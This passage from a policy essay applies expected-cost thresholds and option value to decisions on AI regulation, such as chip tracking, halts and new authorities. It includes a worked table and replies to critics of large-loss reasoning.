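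Barnett makes a similar case for cheap measures such as tracking chips, which let a government order a halt later. But an option has this kind of value only if its owner learns something before it expires. If the study of the valley never arrives, the year's delay achieves nothing. Irving's claim that the basic disagreements won't be settled in time therefore weakens the argument for keeping options open and waiting, and strengthens the argument for deciding now. The two positions are compatible if governments can learn something in time, such as how well AI does research, without learning enough to settle those disagreements.

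Option value can also weigh against restricting AI. Creating a new authority that would be hard to abolish is an irreversible step too, so a government has reason to wait before doing it.

### How likely a threshold has to be

Suppose that acting early costs 1 and missing the threshold costs 100. If early action always works, it is worth taking when the chance of crossing the threshold without it is above 1%. Now suppose that acting also carries a 1% chance of entrenching a harmful authority, at a cost of 50. This adds 0.5 to the expected cost, so the bar rises to 1.5%. In general, a government should act when

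chance of crossing > (cost of acting + chance of harmful authority × its cost) / (cost of missing the threshold × chance that acting works).

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others from the row above.

| Assumption | Expected cost of acting | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Acting costs 1 and always works | 1 | 1% |
| It has a 1% chance of entrenching a harmful authority | 1.5 | 1.5% |
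| It works only half the time | 1.5 | 3% |
| The chance of a harmful authority is 10% | 6 | 12% |
| Acting itself costs 20 | 25 | 50% |

Even an unreliable signal can be useful. When the imagined alarm sounds, the chance of collapse is 14%, so the alarm is false six times out of seven, but 14% is still above every bar except the last. When the alarm does not sound, the chance is about 0.5%, which is below every bar.

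The table also shows when disagreement matters. Somebody who puts the danger at 5% and somebody who puts it at 90% can both support a measure with a bar of 3%, but only the second can support one with a bar of 50%. People therefore don't have to agree about the danger before adopting less burdensome measures such as reporting rules and chip tracking, but a long worldwide halt is harder to justify to somebody who thinks the danger is small. MIRI would object that extinction is far more than five times as bad as a halt, and that the harm assigned to missing the threshold should be much higher than 100.

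### Whether such sums can justify anything

Critics can reply that anyone can win this argument by assuming a large enough loss. If the loss from missing the threshold is a billion instead of 100, a government following the first row should act on a chance of one in a billion. The same reasoning could support a ban on computers, or a race to build superintelligence in case it proves to be the only defence against some other disaster. Refusing to use probabilities makes this worse. A government that minimises its greatest possible regret would act in the second row, where that regret is 98.5 if it does nothing and 1.5 if it acts. By the same rule, it would also take a cheap precaution against any disaster that somebody can imagine.

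The best reply is that enormous losses belong on both sides of the calculation. A permanent tyranny might be about as bad as losing control of AI. If both large losses in the second row are multiplied by a million, the bar falls only from 1.5% to 0.5%, because the expected loss from creating a harmful authority grows too. The bar can fall further only if creating such an authority becomes less likely.

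The published estimates for AI aren't tiny either. Hubinger's is just over 10% and Irving's is about 50%. A sceptic who considers them wild guesses can divide them by ten, leaving roughly 1% and 5%. At 5% the government should still act in the first three rows, while at 1% it shouldn't act in any of them. This disagreement is about how likely the danger is, so evidence can affect it, and it doesn't depend on a one-in-a-billion chance.

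The numbers are invented, so the calculations are more useful for comparing policies than for proving that one is right. For example, a government could issue an emergency order with an expiry date instead of setting up a permanent agency. If the order worked as often as the agency but reduced the chance of entrenching a harmful authority from 10% to 1%, the bar would fall from 12% to 3%.
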